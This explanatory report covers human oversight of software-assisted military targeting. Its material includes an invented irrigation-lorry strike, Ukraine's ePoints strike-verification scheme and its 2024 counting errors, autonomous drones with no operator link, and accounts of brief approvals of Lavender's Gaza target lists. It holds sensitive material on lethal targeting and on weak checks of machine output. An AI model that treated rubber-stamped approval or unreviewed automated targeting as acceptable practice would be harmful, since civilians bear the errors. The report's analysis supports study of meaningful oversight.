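# Human review of automated strike reports: workload, desensitisation and the quality of oversight

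## What a reviewer sees and when the review takes place

Armed forces increasingly use software to find targets, steer weapons towards them and record what the weapons hit. People in control rooms check part of that output. Some check target nominations, which are proposals, produced or ranked by software, to attack a particular person or object. Others check strike reports, which are records, compiled wholly or partly by a machine, of what a weapon hit and with what result. A reviewer is anyone who accepts, rejects or escalates a nomination or a strike report.

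The volumes can be large. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, says that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera feeds, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 1,700 a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran with the help of its targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Neither figure measures how long anyone looked at each target.

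How much a reviewer can change depends first of all on when the review happens: before the attack, during it or after it.

### One strike, from nomination to report

The following strike is invented. A surveillance drone films a lorry beside a barn. The recognition software misclassifies steel irrigation pipes in a rack on the lorry's bed as launch tubes, so it labels the lorry a rocket launcher. Three people will have a chance to notice the error.

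The first reviewer is the approver, who sees a still image with a box around the lorry, the label, a confidence score of 91 per cent, a set of coordinates and a list of weapons within reach. Real screens look much like this. CSIS describes Maven as drawing a yellow box around each potential target in live satellite or drone video. The user picks one, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike without leaving the program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that during the war the software also worked out which unit was best placed to attack and proposed munitions and a direction of approach. The person's role can be smaller still. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan describes a chain in which a person approves the target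 and the system can connect everything else, from sensor to weapon. The account draws on conversations with Palantir, the company behind Maven's software. In trials, a soldier gave the approval over a phone or tablet link.

The approver can accept the nomination, reject it or escalate it. In practice, escalating means holding the nomination while someone flies another pass or finds an older picture of the farm. Nothing irreversible has happened yet, and a rejection would keep the driver alive. But waiting has risks, since a real launcher might fire or drive off during the second pass. The approver looks briefly and accepts.

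After a drone with an explosive charge takes off, a supervisor watches it on a screen that has a moving dot on a map, video from the drone's nose, a countdown and a control that stops the attack. The supervisor has a better view than the approver had, because the video is closer, moving and, by the end, sharp enough to tell a pipe from a tube. The supervisor can break off the attack, divert the drone or let it continue. Breaking off saves the driver, though it may mean losing the drone and may reveal that someone was watching.

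The power to call off a strike lasts only as long as the radio link and the seconds left before impact. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in tests run by Ukraine's defence ministry in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The drone in the article's headline, which Russian forces sent into Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, had no radio link to its operators, so nobody could have called it back. By contrast, Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a drone chose and hit its own target while a pilot stood by on a continuous link.

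Even with a working link, a supervisor has to notice a problem before intervening. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a congressional hearing that September at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation and step in before it caused harm. Research on civilian-style monitoring suggests that the design of the interface affects how well supervisors follow what is happening. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people who monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. Touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, improved participants' situational awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not raise their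 workload. However, the participants were watching for hazards to vehicles and did not have to stop a weapon.

In the invented strike the supervisor lets the drone continue, and the driver dies.

An hour later a third person opens the strike report. It lists a time, coordinates, the entry "rocket launcher, destroyed" and a twelve-second clip that ends in a flash. This reviewer can also accept, reject or escalate, but none of these choices can help the driver. A rejection corrects the record and may trigger an inquiry. It may also change the next strike, which is the strongest reason to do the work well. Software that has confused pipes with launch tubes at one farm is likely to do it again at another, and a commander who learns of the first error can stop accepting that label until someone fixes the software. Reviewers in Ukraine's ePoints scheme, which rewards units for hits that staff confirm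 on video, also work after the strike.

### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

If the third reviewer accepts the report, that is a miss, which means accepting a wrong report. If the lorry had really been a launcher and the reviewer had rejected the report because smoke hid the wreck, that would have been a false alarm, which means rejecting a correct report. The same two terms apply to nominations.

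The harm done by a miss or a false alarm depends on when the review takes place. At approval, a miss can kill someone who should have been spared, while a false alarm leaves a real launcher free to fire. After the strike, a miss puts a false entry in the record and leaves the software's error uncorrected, while a false alarm can send a second weapon against a target that has already been destroyed. An armed force will not learn much from an error total that combines misses with false alarms, or errors at approval with errors after the strike.

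Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. The supervisor shows this bias if they see the pipes clearly but still read them as tubes because the label came first. A miss alone does not prove automation bias, because the approver may have lacked evidence. If every picture they could have obtained was too coarse to tell pipes from tubes, training them to be more sceptical would not have helped.

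### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases dominate public discussion of human review. A system with a human "in the loop" attacks only after a person approves, while a system with a human "on the loop" attacks unless a person stops it. The practical difference appears when the reviewer does nothing, whether from fatigue, distraction or a broken link, because only the second system will then attack.

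In the hypothetical strike, the person who approved it was in the loop, and the person who supervised the drone in flight was on the loop. The person who read the report was neither, and using either term for that review would not change the fact that it took place after the explosion, when the reader could no longer control the strike.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) classifies weapons rather than people. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and rank those targets and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Autonomous weapons designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable form a subclass called operator-supervised weapons.

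In the directive's glossary, a specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a type of target such as a model of tank. This matters to a reviewer because pressing a button marked "approve" does not always select a target in the directive's sense. An officer who approves "the launcher beside this barn" has selected a target, but one who approves "any launcher in this valley" has not.

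That glossary has no entry for "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the directive's 2012 version, had already pointed out that DoD policy never used the phrase and did not require a human in the loop. Hindustan Times reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the definitions may soon change or may already have changed. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely mix up the categories and that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

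In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for dropping the phrase "in the loop" altogether, because a person's place depends on how one defines the process. With adaptive cruise control, a driver who sets the speed and holds the wheel is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must contribute. Mysyshyn made much the same point to Congress: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." DiNapoli would replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires a person to have enough information, time and power to determine whether force is used.

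These objections seem right, but the two phrases are still useful for the narrow purpose of recording what happens by default. Anyone who writes or accepts a reviewer's job description should ask what the system does if the reviewer does not respond, and how many seconds it waits before doing it.

### Independent evidence

In the third reviewer's case, the report reads "rocket launcher" because the software that nominated the lorry copied its own label into the record. The coordinates come from the same drone, and the software also chose where the clip starts and stops. A reviewer who compares these items will find that they agree, but they would also agree if the lorry had been an ambulance. If the system that chose the target also writes the report, a reviewer who reads only the report has no independent evidence that the target was identified correctly.

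Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 labels in every 100 are wrong and the software copies all 100 into its reports. The reviewer then reads 100 entries for destroyed launchers and cannot tell from the wording which 5 are wrong. More time or staff would not help. Now suppose a second drone flies over each site and a person watches its video without seeing the label. If this check reveals the truth in 80% of the wrong cases, the reviewer can catch 4 of the 5.

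Evidence is independent if it did not pass through the system whose output the reviewer is checking. Examples include a visit to the site, wreckage, and footage from another aircraft that a person has interpreted afresh. If the other aircraft's footage goes through the same recognition software, it may independently confirm that something burned at those coordinates, but it can repeat the mistake about what the object was. A source can therefore be independent for one claim in the report, such as the location, but not for another, such as the identity of the object. The original clip is partly independent. A reviewer who watches it with the label hidden can judge it afresh, but sees only the seconds and the angle that the system recorded.

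Modern targeting software makes it harder to track whether a reviewer is seeing independent evidence. Maven lets a user nominate a target, order the strike and then watch its effects through surveillance feeds, all in one program. Using one program does not by itself make the evidence less independent, because a live feed from a different aircraft is still a different view. According to CSIS, one US command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, so material for an independent check ought to exist. But the reviewer needs to know which of those sources the original label was based on.

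Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike relied almost entirely on independent evidence. Hindustan Times, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone missed its most likely target, the propane tanks of a petrol station, and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three people. The drone had no radio link, so there was no video to review. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Two of the drones that flew in that day contained a small commercial computer with unencrypted files, including stored terrain images and the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack. Investigators used these files to work out what the drone was looking for, but they needed the damaged wall to establish what it had hit.

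Reviewers may also have access to evidence and still use it badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI agent as it wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of generating evidence that could have exposed the particular fault. This was civilian work with no lives at stake, but a strike reviewer could make the same mistake. Checking whether the clip shows an explosion is generic, and the strike on the irrigation lorry passes that check. The reviewer might have caught the error by asking what they would see if the target were a farm vehicle.

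### What kinds of evidence exist

No published study appears to have measured how people review reports from fully autonomous weapons, though armed forces may hold such data in secret. Strikes by these weapons are also new. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. The evidence about reviewers comes from similar kinds of work.

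| Evidence | What people do | Distance from reviewing fully autonomous strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Strike-video verification in Ukraine | Staff check footage of real strikes afterwards | Closest in task, but a person has normally picked the target |
| Approval of AI-nominated targets | Officers accept or reject proposals before an attack | Real stakes and machine output, but an earlier decision; mostly testimony and journalism |
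| Drone crews | Crews watch people on screens, strike them and see the result | Real deaths seen remotely, but the crews take part in the attack |
| Content moderators | Staff judge violent images in large numbers | Similar exposure and pace, but no weapon and no part in the deaths |
| Laboratory experiments | Volunteers search for targets or monitor automation | Exact error counts, but short sessions and no deaths |
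| Civilian oversight of AI | People check AI output in offices, clinics and schools | A similar check on a machine, without violence |

The rows are ordered roughly by how closely the evidence resembles the review of strike reports, not by how strong it is. The accounts of officers approving targets, including the disputed ones about Israel's Lavender software, come from real wars, but outsiders rarely learn which approvals were wrong, so nobody can work out an error rate from them. Laboratory experiments are further from the battlefield but are a better guide to how often people miss things, because the experimenter plants the errors and knows every right answer. They are a poor guide to how the work affects people, for which drone crews and moderators are closer comparisons.

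Short duration is also a weakness of the civilian research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops in which experts graded tests to find an AI's mistakes, with no direct time pressure, and it calls for long-term studies of people who do oversight regularly. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed people in their everyday jobs for three months, and describes earlier experiments on people working with AI as typically short laboratory studies. Three months is long for this field, but it is only part of a military posting, and the participants' work did not involve looking at the dead.

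## Checking a report after a strike

The closest published comparison for reviewing strike reports is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints. Drone units upload videos of their attacks, analysts in Kyiv decide which hits to confirm, and the units earn points to spend on equipment. People fly most of these drones, so the analysts are checking a crew's claims. A reviewer of autonomous strikes would be working from a machine's record and might have no human witness to ask.

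### From video to points

Crews upload their videos to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield software, which combines drone feeds, sensor data and troops' reports on a shared map. In *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025), a drone pilot says a claim needs one recording from the attacking drone as it closes in and another, zoomed in on the result, from a second aircraft such as a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes*, a reprinted Washington Post article, also reports that a claim needs at least two supporting videos.

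One video is rarely enough because the attacking drone destroys its own camera. In an example from April 2026 in the same article, a Russian soldier in a field notices the drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run, and the video cuts out. A second video shows a body lying still in a field, and the camera zooms in on the face. Neither video shows the man dying, so a reviewer has to infer his death by checking that the field, the clothing and the time match.

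The second camera provides independent evidence of the damage, but the footage is less independent of the people making the claim, because the unit that wants the points often flies both aircraft and chooses what to upload. An older reward scheme required more corroboration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ukraine Turns Real-Life Kills into Video Game Thrills for Drone Pilots* (2026) quotes a Soviet order of June 1942 that paid fighter pilots 1,000 to 2,000 roubles for each aircraft they shot down. Payment required confirmation from ground forces, photographs and reports from several crews, so some of the witnesses were not in the aircraft whose pilot was paid.

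The two-video rule would also be hard to apply to a fully autonomous drone. If the drone has no radio link, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, nobody receives the first video, and the reviewer depends entirely on whatever else recorded the strike.

Several groups have checked strike reports. In June 2025, Shevko said that teams from the digital ministry and the state communications service did this work. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System* (2025) reports that the minister announced that summer that Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, would verify hits and assign points. Some checking also happens closer to the crews. ERR's *WSJ*, the Estonian broadcaster's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes about ten command centres run by Ukraine's drone forces, where separate experts assess and check the results of attacks.

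Reporters met some of the Kyiv analysts for the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The analysts sort claims into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement*, gives examples from Brave1's director: 20 points for immobilising a tank, 40 for destroying one and 12 for inflicting a casualty. An analyst who cannot tell whether a tank is destroyed or only immobilised is therefore unsure about a difference of 20 points, more than the scheme awards for a casualty. One analyst told the BBC that artillery is the hardest target to judge because Russian crews are good at hiding and digging in. He showed the reporters a drone flying between trees and into a trench that concealed a gun.

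### How many claims there are, and who checks them

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 105,798 confirmed strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June (*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, 2026). The count includes strikes on people, vehicles, weapons and shelters, as well as Russian drones shot down. The ministry published the figures for February to May in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Головне в Україні's *У 2026 році українські дрони уразили понад 300 тисяч російських військових* (2026) reproduces a separate ministry series on strikes on personnel. If both series use the same counting method, they can be combined as follows.

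| Month in 2026 | Confirmed strikes | Average per day | Strikes on personnel | Personnel share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 105,798 | 3,413 | 29,572 | 28% |
| February | about 105,300 | 3,761 | 26,204 | 25% |
| March | about 157,200 | 5,071 | 33,989 | 22% |
| April | 160,729 | 5,358 | 33,961 | 21% |
| May | 181,128 | 5,843 | 30,548 | 17% |
| June | 200,218 | 6,674 | 27,072 | 14% |

The total almost doubled while strikes on personnel fell slightly, so the growth came from other targets. Many of these were probably drones. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces shot down 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months of 2026, all with video that Brave1 verified. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026) lists 32,000 hits on attack and reconnaissance drones for all of 2025. The two counts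 may not cover the same units, because in January the ministry was still planning to award points to air-defence and aviation crews. Even so, a review office that receives twice as many clips may not have twice as many deaths to watch.

The total has kept rising. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives the ministry's October figure as 257,264, or about 8,300 a day.

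These are claims that passed the check, and nobody appears to have published how many failed. Comparing mission reports with confirmed hits doesn't show this, because a mission without a confirmed hit may have missed, lost its signal or produced no usable video. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) says drone operators filed over 3 million reports on missions to engage targets between March and the start of October. They filed them in Mission Control, the part of DELTA that replaced paper mission reports in early 2026. By mid-November, the ministry was claiming just over 2 million confirmed hits for the year so far.

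Software helps with tasks related to checking a report. ERR describes a system that automatically saves the time, place, drone type and munition for each mission. DELTA also includes the Avengers recognition software. In October 2025, Ukraine's defence minister said that DELTA's software took an average of 2.2 seconds to detect enemy equipment and was 70% accurate for what he called unique units, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. Those figures are for finding a vehicle in a video stream. Deciding whether an uploaded clip shows that vehicle destroyed is a different task, which people do in all the published accounts. None of the accounts describes software accepting or rejecting a claim, though Brave1 could be using software to sort clips or look for duplicates without having announced it.

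The number of analysts is also unpublished. The BBC reported only that one analyst's team goes through thousands of hits every day. Without a headcount, outsiders cannot work out how long anyone spends on a clip.

### The December 2024 errors

The account of the scheme's best-documented failure comes from one person, Yurii Butusov, a Ukrainian journalist who had proposed a ranking of this kind. He looked into a dispute among drone commanders and published his findings in *Destruction rating*, which does not name the brigade involved.

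In December 2024 the brigade reported more destroyed targets than any other unit in its area, and more than Ukraine's most successful drone units, including Magyar's Birds. Every unit could see the ranking. Neighbouring units, which had a good idea of what had been happening on that stretch of front, doubted the total. It mattered to them in practice because the ranking affected who received more drones.

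Butusov found that the brigade had not verified its claims the way its neighbours did. It had entered some deaths in the database several times, recorded two four-man assault groups as killed although the video did not show them being killed, and marked an armoured vehicle as destroyed when nothing had hit it.

The team in Kyiv should have caught these errors. But that month the president's office had taken control of drone distribution from Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the scheme, and it was unclear whom the verification team answered to. The discrepancies went unnoticed until the neighbours complained. After a reassessment, the brigade lost 300 points and moved slightly in the ranking. The verification team tightened its procedures and let neighbouring units cross-check strike reports.

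The errors called for different kinds of checking. An analyst who watched the clips carefully could have caught the assault groups and the intact vehicle, because the video contradicted the entry. Careful watching does much less to catch duplicates, because each copy may come with a valid video of a real death, and the duplication shows only when someone compares claims. An office that gives its reviewers more time per clip but no way to compare claims will keep crediting the same death twice.

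The 300-point deduction also suggests that Butusov's examples are only some of the errors. Shevko puts the scheme's initial rate at 3 points for an infantryman. If that rate still applied, eight men who had not died were worth 24 points, and a tank was worth only about 40. Most of the deduction must then have come from duplicates or from errors that Butusov does not list.

By Butusov's account, rival units raised the alarm because the total was implausible, not because anyone had noticed a bad clip. A unit in the middle of the ranking could have made the same mistakes on a smaller scale and attracted no attention. This is evidence against his conclusion that the verification system had proved very good at finding errors quickly. In a later broadcast about the January ranking, *Best UAV units*, Butusov estimated that 99% of the data was accurate, but he gave no method. If he was right and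 the rate still held in June 2026, about 2,000 of that month's confirmed strikes would have been wrong.

Cross-checking by neighbouring units is still a sensible reform, because they know the ground and have a reason to check carefully. But they may also have a reason to dispute valid claims, and Butusov himself warned that units able to see each other's results would compete for targets.

### How rewards shape the reports

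A reviewer sees only what a unit has chosen to submit, and the points influence that choice in both directions.

Some real strikes never become claims. Shevko spoke to a soldier in a drone regiment that flies 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, where crews often have no second aircraft to confirm a hit. Missions without one earn nothing. Closer to the front, a reconnaissance drone may be correcting artillery fire instead of filming when the attack drone hits. The confirmed total therefore leaves out real hits, and probably more of them where filming is difficult.

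Other strikes attract too many claims. A soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. The second practice is hard for a reviewer to detect, because the video is genuine and shows an explosion and a wrecked vehicle. Only earlier footage would show that the vehicle was already useless to the Russians when the drone arrived.

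Even generous behaviour can make the record less accurate. A colonel told Shevko that his unit and another had destroyed three vehicles together, and that both had a claim to one of them. Each commander insisted that the other take the credit, one of them saying, "You need the drones more than we do." The colonel offered this as proof that most units cooperate, and it may be. But when credit is given according to need, the database reflects the units' needs as well as their results, which would distort any later comparison between them.

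Point values also affect which targets crews attack. Early on, when infantry earned little, some teams chased armoured vehicles while Russian soldiers advanced dangerously close, according to Shevko. Commanders then had the value of infantry raised. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* (2025) says that the programme doubled the reward for killing or injuring personnel again in September 2025. It also reports over 18,000 such cases that month, twice as many as in October 2024. The higher reward may have led crews to attack more soldiers, or to film and claim more of the attacks they were already making. The fighting had changed too, as Russia sent more small groups forward on foot. The count alone cannot separate these explanations. (Whether points change how people feel about killing is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

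The most serious gap is that units may be able to withhold video of strikes they do not want reviewed. *Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two US Army lawyers, argues that ePoints can encourage lawful conduct because crews must keep video that someone could later examine. It concedes that public accounts do not establish whether units must submit all their footage. If submission is optional, a crew that fears it has hit civilians can withhold the video and lose only a few points.

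### What a reviewer can establish from footage

The table sets out the main questions about a strike, how far video can answer them and where a reviewer might look next.

| Question | What video can show | What usually stays open | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | The approach, an explosion, fresh damage | Date and place, and whether anyone edited the clip | Original file, mission log, another aircraft |
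| Is it a duplicate? | The same body, wreck or crater in two claims | Whether different angles show one event or two | Other claims for the same time and coordinates |
| What was hit? | The type of object, if the view is close and clear | Decoys, cargo, objects under cover, earlier damage | Older images, wreckage |
| Dead or wounded? | Whether the person moves while the camera is watching | Whether they died, then or later | A later pass, recovered bodies, prisoner records |
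| Combatant or civilian? | A uniform, a weapon, some kinds of behaviour | The status of a person who shows none of these | Earlier surveillance, identity records, witnesses |
| Surrendering or already wounded? | Raised hands, a dropped weapon, crawling | What happened before the clip starts | The uncut recording, the crew's account |
| Who else was there? | People in the open near the target | People in buildings, in vehicles or under trees | Residents, hospitals, a visit to the site |

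Fabricated video is now a realistic concern when checking whether a strike took place. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) found that Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim territory that Russian forces have not taken. Those videos are propaganda aimed at the public, and no published case involves an ePoints claim. A reviewer inside DELTA can also check a clip in a way the public can't, because a faked or recycled clip would have to match a logged mission. This protects against fakes only to the extent that the log is kept independently of the report.

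More footage does not help a reviewer identify what was hit if they have already accepted the label. Suppose a unit had submitted the hypothetical lorry carrying irrigation pipes. One video would show a drone closing on a lorry and the other would show a lorry on fire, which would satisfy the two-video rule. The BBC reports that a multiple rocket launcher earns up to 50 points, so the unit would have no reason to question the software's label. The analyst could still catch the mistake by pausing the approach video at its sharpest frame and checking what is on the lorry's bed.

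Casualty figures tend to lose the distinction between dead and wounded as they are repeated. The ministry's *"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results* counts 240,000 people "killed or critically wounded" in 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's headline described the same people as "over 240,000 invaders eliminated". An analyst at the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that tracks the war, told the Washington Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the two, and that some of the wounded may return to fight. The scheme rewards a casualty either way, so the Kyiv analysts have little reason to decide. If a form forces reviewers to choose "dead" or "wounded", many will guess. "Not moving when the clip ended" is less conclusive, but a reviewer can observe it.

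Video can sometimes settle whether a person was a civilian, even when the people who posted it claim otherwise. Bellini, of Scripps News, examined a clip that Russian military channels had celebrated as the "elimination" of enemy forces outside Kramatorsk. Independent monitors realised that it showed an unarmed young civilian on a bicycle. The drone hit what its pilot had aimed at, so a reviewer who checked only for a hit would have confirmed the strike, even though the caption wrongly described the civilian as enemy forces.

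Most cases are less clear, and specialist investigators are cautious about what they can prove. Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian drone attacks along the Dnipro, lists indicators for judging whether an attack on civilians was deliberate, but presents them as additional data, not sufficient proof. The group also looked for patterns across many attacks, such as repeated strikes on medics and rescuers, which a person reviewing one clip at a time could not notice.

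Whether someone was surrendering may be the hardest question to answer from a short clip. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The soldier in the April video raised his hands and then ran. The Washington Post described his reaction as panic, and that may well be right. A reviewer who wanted to be sure would need to know what he was doing before the clip began and whether he had a weapon within reach. The reviewer would therefore need the uncut recording and the authority to get it.

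### Damage assessment and civilian-harm assessment

Armed forces had formal ways of judging strikes long before ePoints. The main one is battle damage assessment, which estimates what an attack did to its target. US military doctrine divides it into three judgements. Physical damage covers what was broken. Functional damage is how much of the target's ability to do its job has been lost. A bridge may be standing, for example, but unable to carry a tank. Target system assessment is the judgement of how the loss affects the larger system, such as an air-defence network that has lost one radar.

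The ePoints categories cover roughly the first two. "Destroyed" describes a vehicle's condition, and the separate rate for an immobilised tank reflects a rough judgement about function. Nobody can judge the third from a single clip or from a large total. Averre points out that a hit does not necessarily mean the target was destroyed, so 257,264 hits in a month do not mean the Russian army suffered that many losses.

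The reviews also serve different purposes. Brave1 analysts decide whether to reward a unit, while battle damage assessors help a commander decide whether to attack again and so need to know about failures as much as successes. A scheme that rewards confirmed hits will collect much more video of successful attacks than of targets that survived.

Battle damage assessment can still miss the kind of error that killed the lorry driver, because assessors normally start from the intended target and work out what happened to it. If the assessor accepted the label without checking it, the lorry would be counted as a destroyed launcher, and the commander's map would show one launcher fewer than there were in the field.

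Civilian-harm assessment starts from the people who may have been hurt. Under a Pentagon instruction issued in 2023, US forces are meant to assess whether an operation more likely than not harmed civilians, and to consider information from outside the military. Outside information matters because overhead video often misses evidence of harm. It does not show a family in a back room, and relatives or a hospital may report a death days after the strike report is closed.

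Ukraine's analysts do not seem to have this job. *Ready Soldier One* says that the points system does not appear to give leaders the opportunity or the mandate to question operational decisions. It also says that the recordings would be valuable to a proper investigation, since an investigator could see the facts roughly as the crew saw them. But a points claim is a poor trigger for an investigation, because a crew with something to hide can choose not to file one. Mission Control offers a better starting point, because crews now log missions whether or not they claim a hit. An investigator could ask for the footage from missions near a reported civilian death, including those for which no unit claimed points.

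The three kinds of review should also treat doubt differently. Suppose smoke covers the target at the end of the second video. An analyst awarding points can reasonably refuse them until the unit provides better evidence. A damage assessor should ask for another pass, because the gun under the smoke may still be able to fire. An investigator of civilian harm should keep the case open, since a clip that shows no bodies is weak evidence that nobody died. If the form has a single box marked "confirmed", a reviewer cannot record all three answers, and a later reader may mistake a decision about points for a finding that the strike harmed no civilians.

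## Approving a proposed target before a strike

An officer who carelessly approves a proposed target may kill the wrong person within minutes, whereas Ukraine's analysts review strikes that have already happened. Public evidence about approvals before a strike comes mainly from Israel's war in Gaza and the 2026 US war with Iran, and most of it is anonymous testimony.

### What an approver must establish

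An approver has to answer five questions: who or what the target is, whether it is military, whether it is still at the stated location, who else is there, and how much harm the attack would probably do to civilians. The table gives rough estimates of how much progress a trained person could make on each, assuming the relevant images and files are already on the system. Real procedures vary between armies.

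| Question | In seconds | In minutes | In hours or days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the name, picture and coordinates in the nomination match | Whether a second source identifies the same person or object | Whether the original intelligence, such as intercepted calls, really points to this person |
| Military status | A visible weapon or uniform | The age and source of the classification; a recent image against an old one | A person's role, or a building's present use |
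| Location now | A live video feed | A second aircraft's view | Little for a moving target, because the answer will have expired |
| Others present | People in the open | Schools, clinics and homes on a current map | Who lives or works in the building, and at what times |
| Expected civilian harm | Whether an estimate exists and falls below the limit | The effect of a smaller weapon or a different hour | A new estimate from the building's construction and its observed occupants |

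Most of the checks that take seconds compare one part of the nomination with another, so they can expose a mistyped coordinate but usually not a wrong label. Catching the error with the lorry carrying irrigation pipes would have required a closer picture from another pass, which takes minutes.

Information about a building usually stays accurate for longer than information about a person. A building doesn't move and its use tends to change over months or years, so staff can do the slow checks long before a war. A person's recorded location and the list of people nearby may be wrong within minutes. An approver should therefore ask when someone last verified the building's use or last saw the person.

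Armies apply different checks to different kinds of strike. Cox, a former military lawyer, described some of the differences in a comment on Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article about Israel's targeting software. A formal collateral damage estimate, which predicts harm to civilians by a set method, is compulsory only for deliberate targets, roughly those planned in advance. When a target appears during an operation, someone away from the operations centre does a shortened version, and an attack in defence of troops needs no formal estimate. The law of war still applies in each case. Cox also said that a lawyer does not have to review every file. He had taken part in thousands of these reviews, and said his objections had prevented civilian casualties several times.

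A lawful strike can still be a mistake. According to an article in War on the Rocks, under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike lawfully, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. The article describes a hypothetical commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. An approver who had only the drone video and the nomination would not learn about the talks.

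### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that gathers data about people in Gaza and classes some of them as likely members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) described its use early in the war, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

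According to the officers, the armed groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a software error. Checking that the target was male could catch that error, but it could not catch a man whom the software had wrongly marked. Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10% and said that the army knew this.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, repeats the sources' figure of 37,000 Palestinian men whom the software marked as potential targets. One officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to review them all at 20 seconds each. If one in ten was wrong, the list contained 3,700 men who should not have been on it, and checking that each target was male would have removed none of them. This is not an estimate of how many people were wrongly killed, because nobody has shown that officers approved everyone on the list.

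Officers seem to have checked targets more thoroughly early on. Common Dreams quotes an officer identified as B., who told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds" but that "at first" officers had done checks. B. said they cut back after finding that Lavender was usually right. One would expect automation bias to develop this way, but one officer's recollection is weaker evidence than the experiments in a later section.

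The Israeli military rejected the account. In a reply to the Guardian, which Elliott quotes, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe Lavender's output as a very preliminary step. They say the recommendations go to a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them and, according to Mimran, sometimes send proposals back.

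The two accounts are partly compatible. Both sides agree that software compiled the information and that a person approved the attack, and Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. He suggests that the official account describes how the process was supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. The 20 seconds may also have covered only one step. The officer who gave that figure said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage, so someone else may have spent longer assessing the risk to people nearby. That would not have helped a man whom the software had wrongly marked, because reviewers at that step took his status as settled.

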